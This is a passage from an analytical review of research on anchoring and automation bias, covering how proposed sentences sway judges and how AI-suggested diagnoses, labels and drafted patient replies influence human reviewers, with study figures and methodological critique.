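Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that recording a first answer may have made their participants more attached to it, which could partly explain the low RAIR. Guo and colleagues found signs that answering first has an effect when they reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction along with the question. Those who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly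 higher discrimination loss. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first decision, so most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from a procedure that few offices use.

Rosbach and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting pathologists' unaided estimates two weeks before showing them the AI's. The delay makes people less likely to remember and defend their first answer, but it also makes their answers more likely to change without any advice, so the AI may not have caused every apparent negative consultation. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting the first answer with a model of how people decide without AI, much as Himmelstein and Budescu did for calorie estimates. This avoids the interruption, but a wrong prediction could make a reviewer look misled by a draft that didn't change their answer.

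### When several answers are defensible

Many drafts have no single right answer to check them against. Two experienced housing officers could read the same complaint about a winter without heating and reasonably offer different amounts of compensation. Raees and Papangelis note that such cases are common with generative AI and that researchers have done little to develop measures for them.

Researchers can still measure how much a draft influences the decision by assigning drafts at random. Suppose 200 officers read the same file. A random half receive a draft that upholds the complaint, and the rest receive one that rejects it. Senior staff have agreed beforehand that both drafts are defensible. If 60 of the first 100 officers uphold the complaint and 35 of the second 100 do, the estimated effect of the draft is 25 percentage points, give or take about 13 for chance. If the true effect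 is 25 points, at least a quarter of the officers would have decided differently with the other draft. The share could be higher, because any officers who react against a draft cancel out some of those who follow it.

A third group without a draft would show how much each draft changed the officers' decisions. If 50 of 100 officers in that group uphold the complaint, the favourable draft raised the rate by 10 percentage points and the unfavourable draft lowered it by 15.

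For amounts of money, the office can use the anchoring index, which is the difference between the median decisions divided by the difference between the drafts. If officers who see a draft of £200 settle on a median of £300, and those who see £600 settle on £460, the index is 160 / 400 = 0.4. The office can also compare the £160 with how much officers differ without a draft. If two officers without a draft typically differ by £150 on the same file, the choice of draft matters about as much to the tenant as the choice of officer.

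If a different draft would have changed the outcome for a quarter of tenants with identical complaints, the office has good reason to call the drafts' influence excessive, even if it could defend each letter on its own.

The officers may have behaved reasonably, since they might have assumed that the draft reflected someone's assessment of the case. The office could test this by telling some of them that the draft was chosen at random. They might still find its arguments convincing, so the cleanest test would give them a verdict without reasons.

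The office should measure quality separately. Senior staff could grade the final letters without knowing which draft, if any, each officer had received. Letters based on either draft might be clearer and more thorough than letters written from scratch. If so, the office would have to decide whether better letters are worth having when the verdict depends partly on the draft.

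## Judges and the sentences proposed to them

As with the tenant's complaint, experienced people can read the same sentencing file and defend very different answers. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?* that German judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison for one shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years for a rape case. Before the judge decides, the prosecutor and the defence each ask for a specific sentence at the end of the trial. Researchers usually measure the influence of these requests by giving comparable lawyers the same file but varying the sentence requested.

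### Prosecutors' demands

Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler published the best-known early experiments in 2001. According to the teaching site InThinking, the first tested 19 young trial judges averaging about nine months' experience. They read about an alleged rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 34 months in prison or, according to the teaching notes *Anchoring bias*, 2 months. The average sentence was 28.7 months after the high demand and 18.8 after the low one. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is 9.9 / 32, or 0.31.

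Another of the experiments tested 16 judges who had more than 15 years' experience on average. This time a first-year computer science student proposed the sentence, and the judges had little reason to think that the student knew anything about sentencing. *Anchoring effect* reports that the judges' sentences were still almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when the demand was 12, an anchoring index of about 0.36.

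These samples are very small. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, calculated effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 1.58 for the young judges and 0.92 for the experienced ones. Both are large, but the confidence interval for the experienced judges includes zero, so that experiment alone doesn't establish that experienced judges anchor on such demands.

### Demands that contain no information

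A judge could reasonably give a real prosecutor's demand some weight, since the prosecutor has legal training and knows the evidence. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tried to rule out this explanation by using numbers that judges had less and less reason to treat as informative.

Researchers first tested 42 legal professionals on a rape case. A journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years, a question that should have been irrelevant to their decision. Sentences were 32% longer after the three-year question, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*.

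The next experiment had 39 participants, all practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either 3 or 9 months on probation, but participants read in the instructions that this number was random and did not reflect any legal expertise. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, the average sentence was about 4 months after the low demand and about 6 months after the high one.

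Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in a third experiment 52 people produced it themselves by rolling a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. They wrote the result on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. In a passage reproduced on Quotewise, Kahneman gives the average sentences as 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9, which gives an index of 0.50.

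Kahneman calls these participants judges, but Englich describes them as junior lawyers with their first practical experience of criminal cases. So the evidence that sitting judges are influenced by a number they know is random comes from the previous experiment, whose 39 participants also included prosecutors.

After deciding, 79% of the people who had rolled the dice said that the number was not relevant to their sentence. Englich suggests that the 21% who said it was relevant may have noticed its influence without thinking that it should have had any.

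In the fourth experiment, participants again rolled dice, but before choosing a sentence they sorted words on a screen into arguments for and against the defendant. They recognised incriminating arguments faster after a high roll than after a low one, as selective accessibility predicts. Harris and colleagues could not replicate a similar result with car prices, so this one needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

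The dice experiment is a good answer to the objection that people follow a demand because it is informative, since nobody who has just rolled a 9 can think the number reflects the seriousness of a theft. However, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, point out that the task was so strange that participants may not have taken it seriously. The experiment also doesn't address doubts about small samples or imaginary cases.

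Later results suggest that irrelevant numbers don't always have much effect. In a 2005 experiment, Englich had a courtroom spectator shout a demand for either five years in prison or the defendant's release. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, report that the anchoring effect could disappear when participants didn't have to evaluate the demand. Bystranowski and colleagues' figures for the experiment's two comparisons are 0.92 and 0.16. If the effect depends on evaluating the number, a judge who ignores a spectator's demand might not be influenced by it, but a reviewer has to evaluate the draft.

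### The defence's request and the order of speeches

In German courts the defence speaks after the prosecution, so it might be able to correct the prosecutor's influence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this in 2005 by asking 42 people to act as defence lawyers in the rape case. Some read that the prosecutor wanted a sentence of 12 months, and others read 34 months. They recommended anything from acquittal to 30 months, with longer sentences when the prosecutor had asked for more (d = 1.25).

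When the researchers asked participants about strategy, none reported trying to move closer to the prosecutor as a tactic, though a lawyer may look unreasonable by asking for an acquittal when the prosecutor wants almost three years. Participants said they had aimed for an acquittal, probation or the lowest possible sentence.

The researchers then showed each defence recommendation, together with the prosecutor's demand that had preceded it, to another group of 42 judges and prosecutors. This group's sentences also followed the prosecutor's demand (d = 1.06), and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute most of the effect to the defence's recommendation. Similarly, when an office relies on a second reviewer to correct the first, a draft that both have read may sway them in the same direction.

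Englich concluded that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first. In work with Rost, she found that judges gave lower sentences when they heard the defence's demand first, even though both demands were the same. In the shoplifting case, the prosecutor's demand had no effect if participants had already heard the defence ask for one month.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the order of the speeches with a much larger sample of 475 German law students. Participants read a detailed file about a man who saw his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. German law allows a wide range of sentences for manslaughter, so the researchers could vary both demands while keeping them plausible. They preregistered their predictions and did not ask participants whether the demands were too high or too low. The table shows the demands and average sentences in months.

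| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the speeches made almost no difference. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. Participants could turn back to either speech while deciding, which may have weakened any effect of order. But real judges take notes and can do the same, so this seems a fair test of what would happen in court. The larger sample and preregistration also make this result more convincing than Englich and Rost's.

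The sentences varied more when the two demands were further apart. When the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation was 14 months for demands 30 months apart and 31 months for demands 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some people followed the prosecution and others the defence. They may be right, but the spread would also have grown if everyone had compromised and people had differed in how much weight they gave each demand.

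A second number, or counter-anchor, can partly offset the first. In their summary for The Volokh Conspiracy, however, Rachlinski and colleagues wrote that counter-anchors are ineffective because people focus on one of the available numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues found mixed evidence. In studies with a control group, the main anchor had a smaller effect when a counter-anchor was present (0.40 compared with 0.63). In studies that compared high and low anchors, its effect was larger with a counter-anchor, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

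Better arguments may not help the defence as much as a lower proposed sentence. Englich and Rost asked experienced judges to rate arguments for the defence in the shoplifting case, then gave other participants either the three strongest or the three weakest. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but the prosecutor's proposed sentence affected their decisions and the quality of the arguments didn't. If this result holds more widely, a reviewer could recognise that a draft's reasoning is poor and still end up close to its answer.

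### Judges and numbers they should ignore

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie have studied anchoring mainly in American judges attending training conferences. The judges decide an invented case in which the researchers vary one detail at random. This approach has produced larger samples of sitting judges than the German experiments did. The table shows five of their earlier comparisons as Rachlinski and colleagues describe them, with sample and effect sizes from Bystranowski and colleagues.

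| Participants | Number that some of them saw | Effect on decisions | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 federal magistrate judges | $75,000, in a baseless motion claiming that the case was worth too little for a federal court | Average award of $882,000 instead of $1,249,000 | 0.42 |
| 100 judges | $175,000, which the plaintiff had been willing to accept in settlement talks | Lower awards | 0.58 |
| 75 judges | $10 million, the least the plaintiff would accept in settlement talks | Higher awards | 0.86 |
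| 103 bankruptcy judges | 21%, the original interest rate on a loan | Higher new rate | 0.37 |
| 82 administrative law judges | $415,300, awarded to someone on a television court show | Median award of $50,000 instead of $6,250 | 0.69 |

The materials reminded judges that the rules of evidence forbid them to use what they learn in settlement talks. The bankruptcy judges had also read that the Supreme Court considered the original interest rate irrelevant. Telling reviewers to disregard a number is therefore not enough to remove its influence.

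The judges may not have been irrational. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that most of these numbers could have been informative. A plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may know that the injury is less serious than it looks, and a lender may charge 21% because the borrower is a poor risk. Using such facts can make an estimate more accurate even when the law forbids it.

The 2015 paper added four experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years. A judge who would write "3 years" on one form might write "30 months" on another. Nobody had proposed a sentence to the judges, so the form itself can influence a decision even without a draft.

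Judges also awarded more compensation when they knew about a legal cap on awards. A cap should either lower an award or leave it unchanged, but judges seem to have treated it as an anchor. The effect size was 0.46 for 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 for 58 American ones. In a third experiment, judges sentenced two defendants and gave different sentences depending on which case came first. When people review drafts one after another, each decision may likewise affect the next.

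The fourth experiment reused the television award, probably the least relevant number in the series. It again influenced the judges, but less than before. Relative to judges who saw no figure, the effect was 0.33 for a low award and 0.14 for a high one, with about 150 judges in each comparison. The effect of the high award could easily be due to chance. The original jump from $6,250 to $50,000 therefore probably exaggerates how much a number like this usually matters.

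### The pooled results

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom had legal training. They separated studies comparing an anchor with no anchor from those comparing a high anchor with a low one.

| | Anchor compared with no anchor (d) | High anchor compared with low anchor (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
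| Civil cases | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Criminal cases | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all studies were 0.44 to 0.73 without a high anchor for comparison and 0.69 to 1.12 with one. Even the effect with a high anchor is smaller than any of the four effects in Many Labs, perhaps because case files and legal knowledge give people more to rely on.

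If researchers tend to publish only large or significant effects, small studies with weak results will be missing from the literature. To correct for this publication bias, Bystranowski and colleagues estimated that 14 effects were missing from each group of studies, based on the lopsided pattern of the published results. They warn that such methods work poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it does here, so the corrected averages of 0.40 and 0.62 are rough estimates. But the uncorrected averages are probably too high.

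Effects were smaller in criminal cases than in civil ones, possibly because criminal law usually sets a minimum and maximum sentence, while an award of damages may have no upper limit. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though, and the figure of 0.46 for criminal cases is very uncertain.

In the same data, the anchor still had an effect when people read longer case descriptions, which weakens the objection that short ones leave people with little else to rely on. In studies with a control group, the effect was 0.55 for written cases of up to about 1,000 words and 0.43 for longer ones. In comparisons of high and low anchors, the effects were nearly the same, at 0.95 for the shorter cases and 0.91 for the longer ones. A longer file may therefore reduce the effect a little.

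### Whether legal expertise protects judges

Legal expertise might offer some protection against anchoring, but apparently not much. Legal professionals were slightly less affected than laypeople in both groups of studies, but neither difference was statistically significant. The professional category includes 244 law students, who may have narrowed the difference.

Englich makes a stronger claim, that expertise doesn't reduce the bias at all. Her evidence includes the second part of the 2005 experiment, where only some of the 42 judges and prosecutors had experience of criminal cases. Both groups followed the demands to a similar degree, but with so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

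The experienced participants were much more confident in their sentences, but their confidence had no relationship to how strongly the demand influenced them. If this is also true of other professions, an office shouldn't let its most confident reviewers skip checks designed to reduce anchoring.

*Soziale Informationsverarbeitung in der juristischen Urteilsfindung* reports a large German replication that reproduced the anchoring effect in both 229 junior barristers and 600 law students. The German results are therefore unlikely to be flukes of small samples, although the replication included no experienced judges.

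### Evidence from real courts

Judges in experiments know that nobody will go to prison. They might think harder about a real defendant, and they would also have time to discuss the case and reasons to explain their decision. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) asks how the safeguards in court procedure affect the biases that psychologists have found in students. In one experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues cite, requiring administrative law judges to explain their awards did not help, and the judges were still influenced by an irrelevant number.

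Court records usually can't show whether a proposed sentence influenced the judge. In a California court, judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in more than 80% of cases, but agreement alone doesn't show influence. Studies of Spanish and German court files similarly find that sentences follow prosecutors' demands, but this would also happen if prosecutors simply asked for harsher sentences in more serious cases.

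Better evidence comes from Maryland, where judges receive a form with a sentence recommended under the state's guidelines, and the people who fill in the forms sometimes miscalculate it. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used these errors to study how sentences change when the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the crime, and found that the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences. This is close to an experiment with real defendants, although errors may be more common in complicated cases, which could differ in other ways.

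The judges had good reason to trust an official form, so they were not necessarily biased. Checking the calculation would probably help more than warning judges about anchoring.

There is also evidence that real deliberation weakens the effect, at least for damages. Shari Diamond and colleagues analysed videotapes of actual jury deliberations and concluded that people had overstated the danger of bias from lawyers' requests. Real jurors seemed more willing to reject a plaintiff's figure than mock jurors usually are. By contrast, judges in Taiwan who set compensation for the unlawful use of land relied heavily on the amounts the parties suggested. Those amounts may have contained useful information about the land, so we can't tell how much of this reliance was a mistake.

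### How much of a demand's influence is bias

One way to estimate the share due to bias is to compare the parties' demands with numbers irrelevant to the case. Bystranowski and colleagues made this comparison across studies that used high and low anchors. The effect was 1.08 when the number came from one of the parties and 0.72 when it was irrelevant. If the two sets of studies were otherwise alike, about two thirds of a demand's influence would be due to bias.

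The studies used different cases and participants, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. In 2015, Andreas Glöckner and Englich compared relevant and irrelevant demands within the same experiment. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated effects of 1.49 for relevant demands and 0.74 for irrelevant ones. By these figures, irrelevant demands had about half the effect of relevant ones. But each figure comes from only 44 people, and Imhoff and Nickolaus describe the 2015 paper as finding no effect of irrelevant anchors.

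Bias could therefore account for anywhere from very little to more than half of a proposed sentence's influence. Even if it accounts for more than half, judges could still defend a good deal of that influence.

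## Reviewing AI-suggested diagnoses and labels

Unlike criminal sentences, most mammograms and tables of figures can be checked against a correct answer. When the AI suggests a diagnosis or a label, researchers can therefore count how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones. Some researchers use mistakes the AI makes on its own, while others insert mistakes deliberately.

### Radiologists and deliberately wrong ratings

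In the best-known experiment with planted errors, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

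These are large drops, but the radiologists didn't simply copy the AI. Its suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, so copying them all would have scored 70%. The reported percentages imply that the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 right and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they changed about a fifth of the right ones and corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. They had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which is a different problem from trusting the AI too much.

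The figures compare mammograms where the AI's suggestion was right with mammograms where it was wrong. They don't compare readings with and without a suggestion, so the whole drop is due to the AI only if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to read than the other 28. The AI was also wrong 30% of the time, which is more often than most hospitals would knowingly accept.

It may not matter much whether suggestions come from an AI or a person. In an earlier experiment described by Roy and colleagues, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate under either label. This fits the Dutch experiments on teachers' employment, where people followed an algorithm no more often than a human expert.

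### Physicians and an AI that cites its sources

Chanda and colleagues studied a more recent kind of system, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. They chose Llama-4 Scout partly because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change the original choice. The invitation didn't mention that some of the AI's answers were wrong, and the physicians never found out which ones were. The model made these errors on its own, and the researchers did not plant any.

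The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions after they saw the AI's answers. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Where only the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time (RAIR). Where only they were right, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (RSR; 95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). The two scores add up to 129%, compared with 100% if they had followed the AI at random, so the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

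The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' final answers were 90% accurate when the AI was right and 34% accurate when it was wrong, a gap of 56 percentage points. But a gap of 21 points existed before the physicians saw the AI's answers, because the questions the AI got wrong were also harder for them. If the study had recorded only final answers, as in the mammogram figures, more than a third of the gap would have been wrongly attributed to the AI's influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors at random.

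The AI was wrong in only 17 of the 23 lost answers. In the other six, the AI agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway. Some of the improvement might likewise have come from thinking again, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. However, in the 44 decisions where the AI and the physician's first answer were both wrong, no physician ended up right. Those questions were probably difficult, but a second look doesn't seem to have achieved much by itself.

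The physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, although the paper's title warns of "false reliance". They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right and gave up a right answer in 17 where it was wrong. Copying the AI every time would have given them a score of 87.5%, about five points higher than they achieved. On this evidence, researchers who think people give advice too little weight have as good a case as those who worry about bias. A hospital might still care more about the 17 cases, because the AI could lead a physician to harm a patient they would otherwise have treated correctly.

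### Why a citation can mislead

Whether the physicians followed the AI depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one cited passage supported its answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the physician was right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

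The physicians resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) when they did. In the other 15 cases, they gave up their own right answer. The groups are very small, and the confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, but the difference between the two rates is too large to dismiss as chance.

The physicians were sensible to rely on the citations. In the disagreements where either the physician or the AI was right, the AI was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support (121 of 144) and 67% when the physician saw none (50 of 75). One could defend following a first answer on the grounds that the physicians looked for evidence, found it and updated in the right direction. They seem to have been too cautious when they found no support, because the AI was still right twice as often as they were.

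A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often failed to notice the difference. Believing that a passage supported the AI's answer made them switch to it nearly as often when the AI was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%), so by then they had little ability left to catch an error.

It is also possible that physicians who were already persuaded by the AI's answer rated the cited passages more generously, since they saw the answer first. Researchers would have to vary the citations at random to rule this out. Chanda and colleagues cite one experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random, though it measured non-experts' self-reported trust, not their behavior.

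People who check longer pieces of AI work give similar reasons for their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants judged whether AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, had produced correct results. Six of those who accepted a wrong result said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and four mentioned the evidence it displayed. One of them wrote that the agent showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

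Developers could instead have the program withhold its answer when its confidence is low, which is called selective prediction. A 2025 study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that this reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). Perhaps some clinicians took a withheld answer to mean that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error.

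### Checking labels in bulk

Much of the work of reviewing AI suggestions happens outside medicine. Companies that need labelled data, for example, often have a program suggest the labels and pay people to correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of work with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions presented as an AI's suggestion, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Beck and colleagues had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first three either all correct or all wrong, then scored participants on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. They also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would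 earn a bonus. The bonus made no clear difference.

Having to enter the correct figure made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, which is consistent with avoiding extra work, but they also overturned fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Office staff who have to write a new draft whenever they reject one will probably reject fewer drafts, and whether that does harm depends on how good the drafts are.

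Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also overturned more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations measure these attitudes when choosing reviewers.

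That advice may not apply to an accurate program, because sceptics have an advantage when more than half of the suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong suggestions but rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 50% of wrong ones and rejects 5% of right ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is still right 80% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 90.5%. Beck and colleagues also measured people's attitudes without trying to change them, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not have the same effect.

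The type of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied between groups. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

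Anchoring can't explain that last result, since nearly four fifths of participants moved away from a right answer. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to judge the suggestion, which may also be why they accepted so many errors about the rules. No group worked without suggestions, so the number of people who would have made the same mistakes alone is unknown.

Comparing reviewers' answers may not reveal anchoring. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers often judge the quality of pre-labelled data by how often reviewers agree, but reviewers who all saw the same wrong label may agree because they all accepted it.

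### Whether reviewers learn that the AI is unreliable

The first three suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. This is surprising if people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found. Participants may have judged every table afresh, or many of those who saw three wrong suggestions may never have realised they were wrong.

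*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, and a separate group of students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still trusted it.

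When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the model that had always been right and 48% for the other, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a model's record made no difference. Participants trusted the models highly at first, and their trust fell only when they had evidence of mistakes. They generally resisted false arguments no better than true ones, except when they were already very confident in their own answer.

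Deferring to the model was reasonable at first for people who were doing no better than chance. But after four wrong answers in a row, still following it nearly half the time hurt their results, and they saw no sign of the errors in the conversations. Jones and colleagues note that in earlier studies people could sometimes detect a poor adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. So a reviewer who knows the subject may learn from experience how often a program is wrong, but one who doesn't could use it for years without finding out.

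In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Gaube and colleagues found no such difference, but they used the same advice throughout and varied only whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Jones and colleagues' human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the models may have been more persuasive because they argued better. Conversations with a model were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, so studies of people reviewing suggested labels may understate the influence of an AI that can argue back.

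### How the designs affect the results

The four experiments differ in ways that make their headline figures hard to compare.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of suggestions that were wrong | Did reviewers answer first? | Result when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | No | 20% of ratings correct among the inexperienced, 46% among the very experienced |
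| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 12.5% | Yes | 34% of final answers correct, down from 52% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 57% of those scored | No | Caught 82% of misspelt figures but 31% of errors about the rules |
| Jones and colleagues | 123 students in the first of four experiments | None, half or all of the first four | Yes | After four wrong answers, the AI persuaded 21% with feedback and 48% without |

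Reviewers' expectations about errors also differed. Beck and colleagues' participants had practised on one right and one wrong suggestion, and every screen asked them whether the figure was correct, so they knew they were supposed to look for errors. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had no such warning. A low rate of catching errors may reflect poor judgment if reviewers know that errors are common, but it could reflect reasonable trust if they have good reason to think errors are rare, as Rastogi and colleagues' participants did.

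The physicians in the dermatology study all answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, so they may have resisted its advice, right or wrong, more than physicians who open a file that already contains one. Answering first did not keep Jones and colleagues' participants from being swayed, though they had less reason to be confident in their answers.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Expertise did little to keep judges from being influenced by the sentences other people proposed. It seems to help more when there is a right answer the expert can check for. The very experienced radiologists were hardly more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right, but they were more than twice as likely to give the correct rating when it was wrong. They still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, and the groups were small, with only 27 radiologists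 in the experiment.

The 2025 review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found a similar pattern across studies of AI explanations. Nine of the studies it covers reported automation bias. Four did not, and all four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it and earned more by finishing quickly. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. The studies differed in many other ways, and experts may have tried harder, so the comparison can't show that knowledge made the difference. But it is a good reason not to assume that results from online workers apply to professionals.

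Some evidence points the other way. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The program raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. The best readers may have been able to find cancers that the program missed, so their sensitivity would have fallen more if they assumed unmarked areas were healthy. Six readers are too few to be conclusive, but an average over all readers would have hidden the harm.

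General knowledge about AI may not replace knowledge of the subject. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate despite their training in AI literacy.

Experts may also protect themselves by checking an AI's work more often. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals with varying data-science experience to think aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who handed more of the work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, so they finished less of the test.

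With 20 people and no random assignment, the study can't show how much of the difference was due to expertise. It does suggest that managers can see the time spent checking more easily than the errors it prevents, so a manager who judges reviewers by how much they finish could reward those who check least.

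## Reviewing AI-drafted text and analytical choices

Unlike a label, which a reviewer must accept or reject, a drafted letter can be changed in one sentence and otherwise kept. Much of the research on how well people edit drafts concerns replies to messages that patients send their doctors, because some hospitals already use language models to draft these replies.

### Replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer messages in a simulated inbox that supplied AI-drafted replies. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors and sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

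Based on these figures, doctors sent roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts with the error intact after editing something else. Requiring doctors to edit every draft would probably not help much with such errors.

Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. The model was GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it compared edited drafts with replies that doctors wrote alone. Six radiation oncologists answered questions from invented cancer patients. The median length was 34 words for the replies they wrote themselves, 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the drafts after editing. Applied to length, the single-anchor version of the anchoring index gives:

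(160 − 34) / (169 − 34) = 126 / 135 = 0.93

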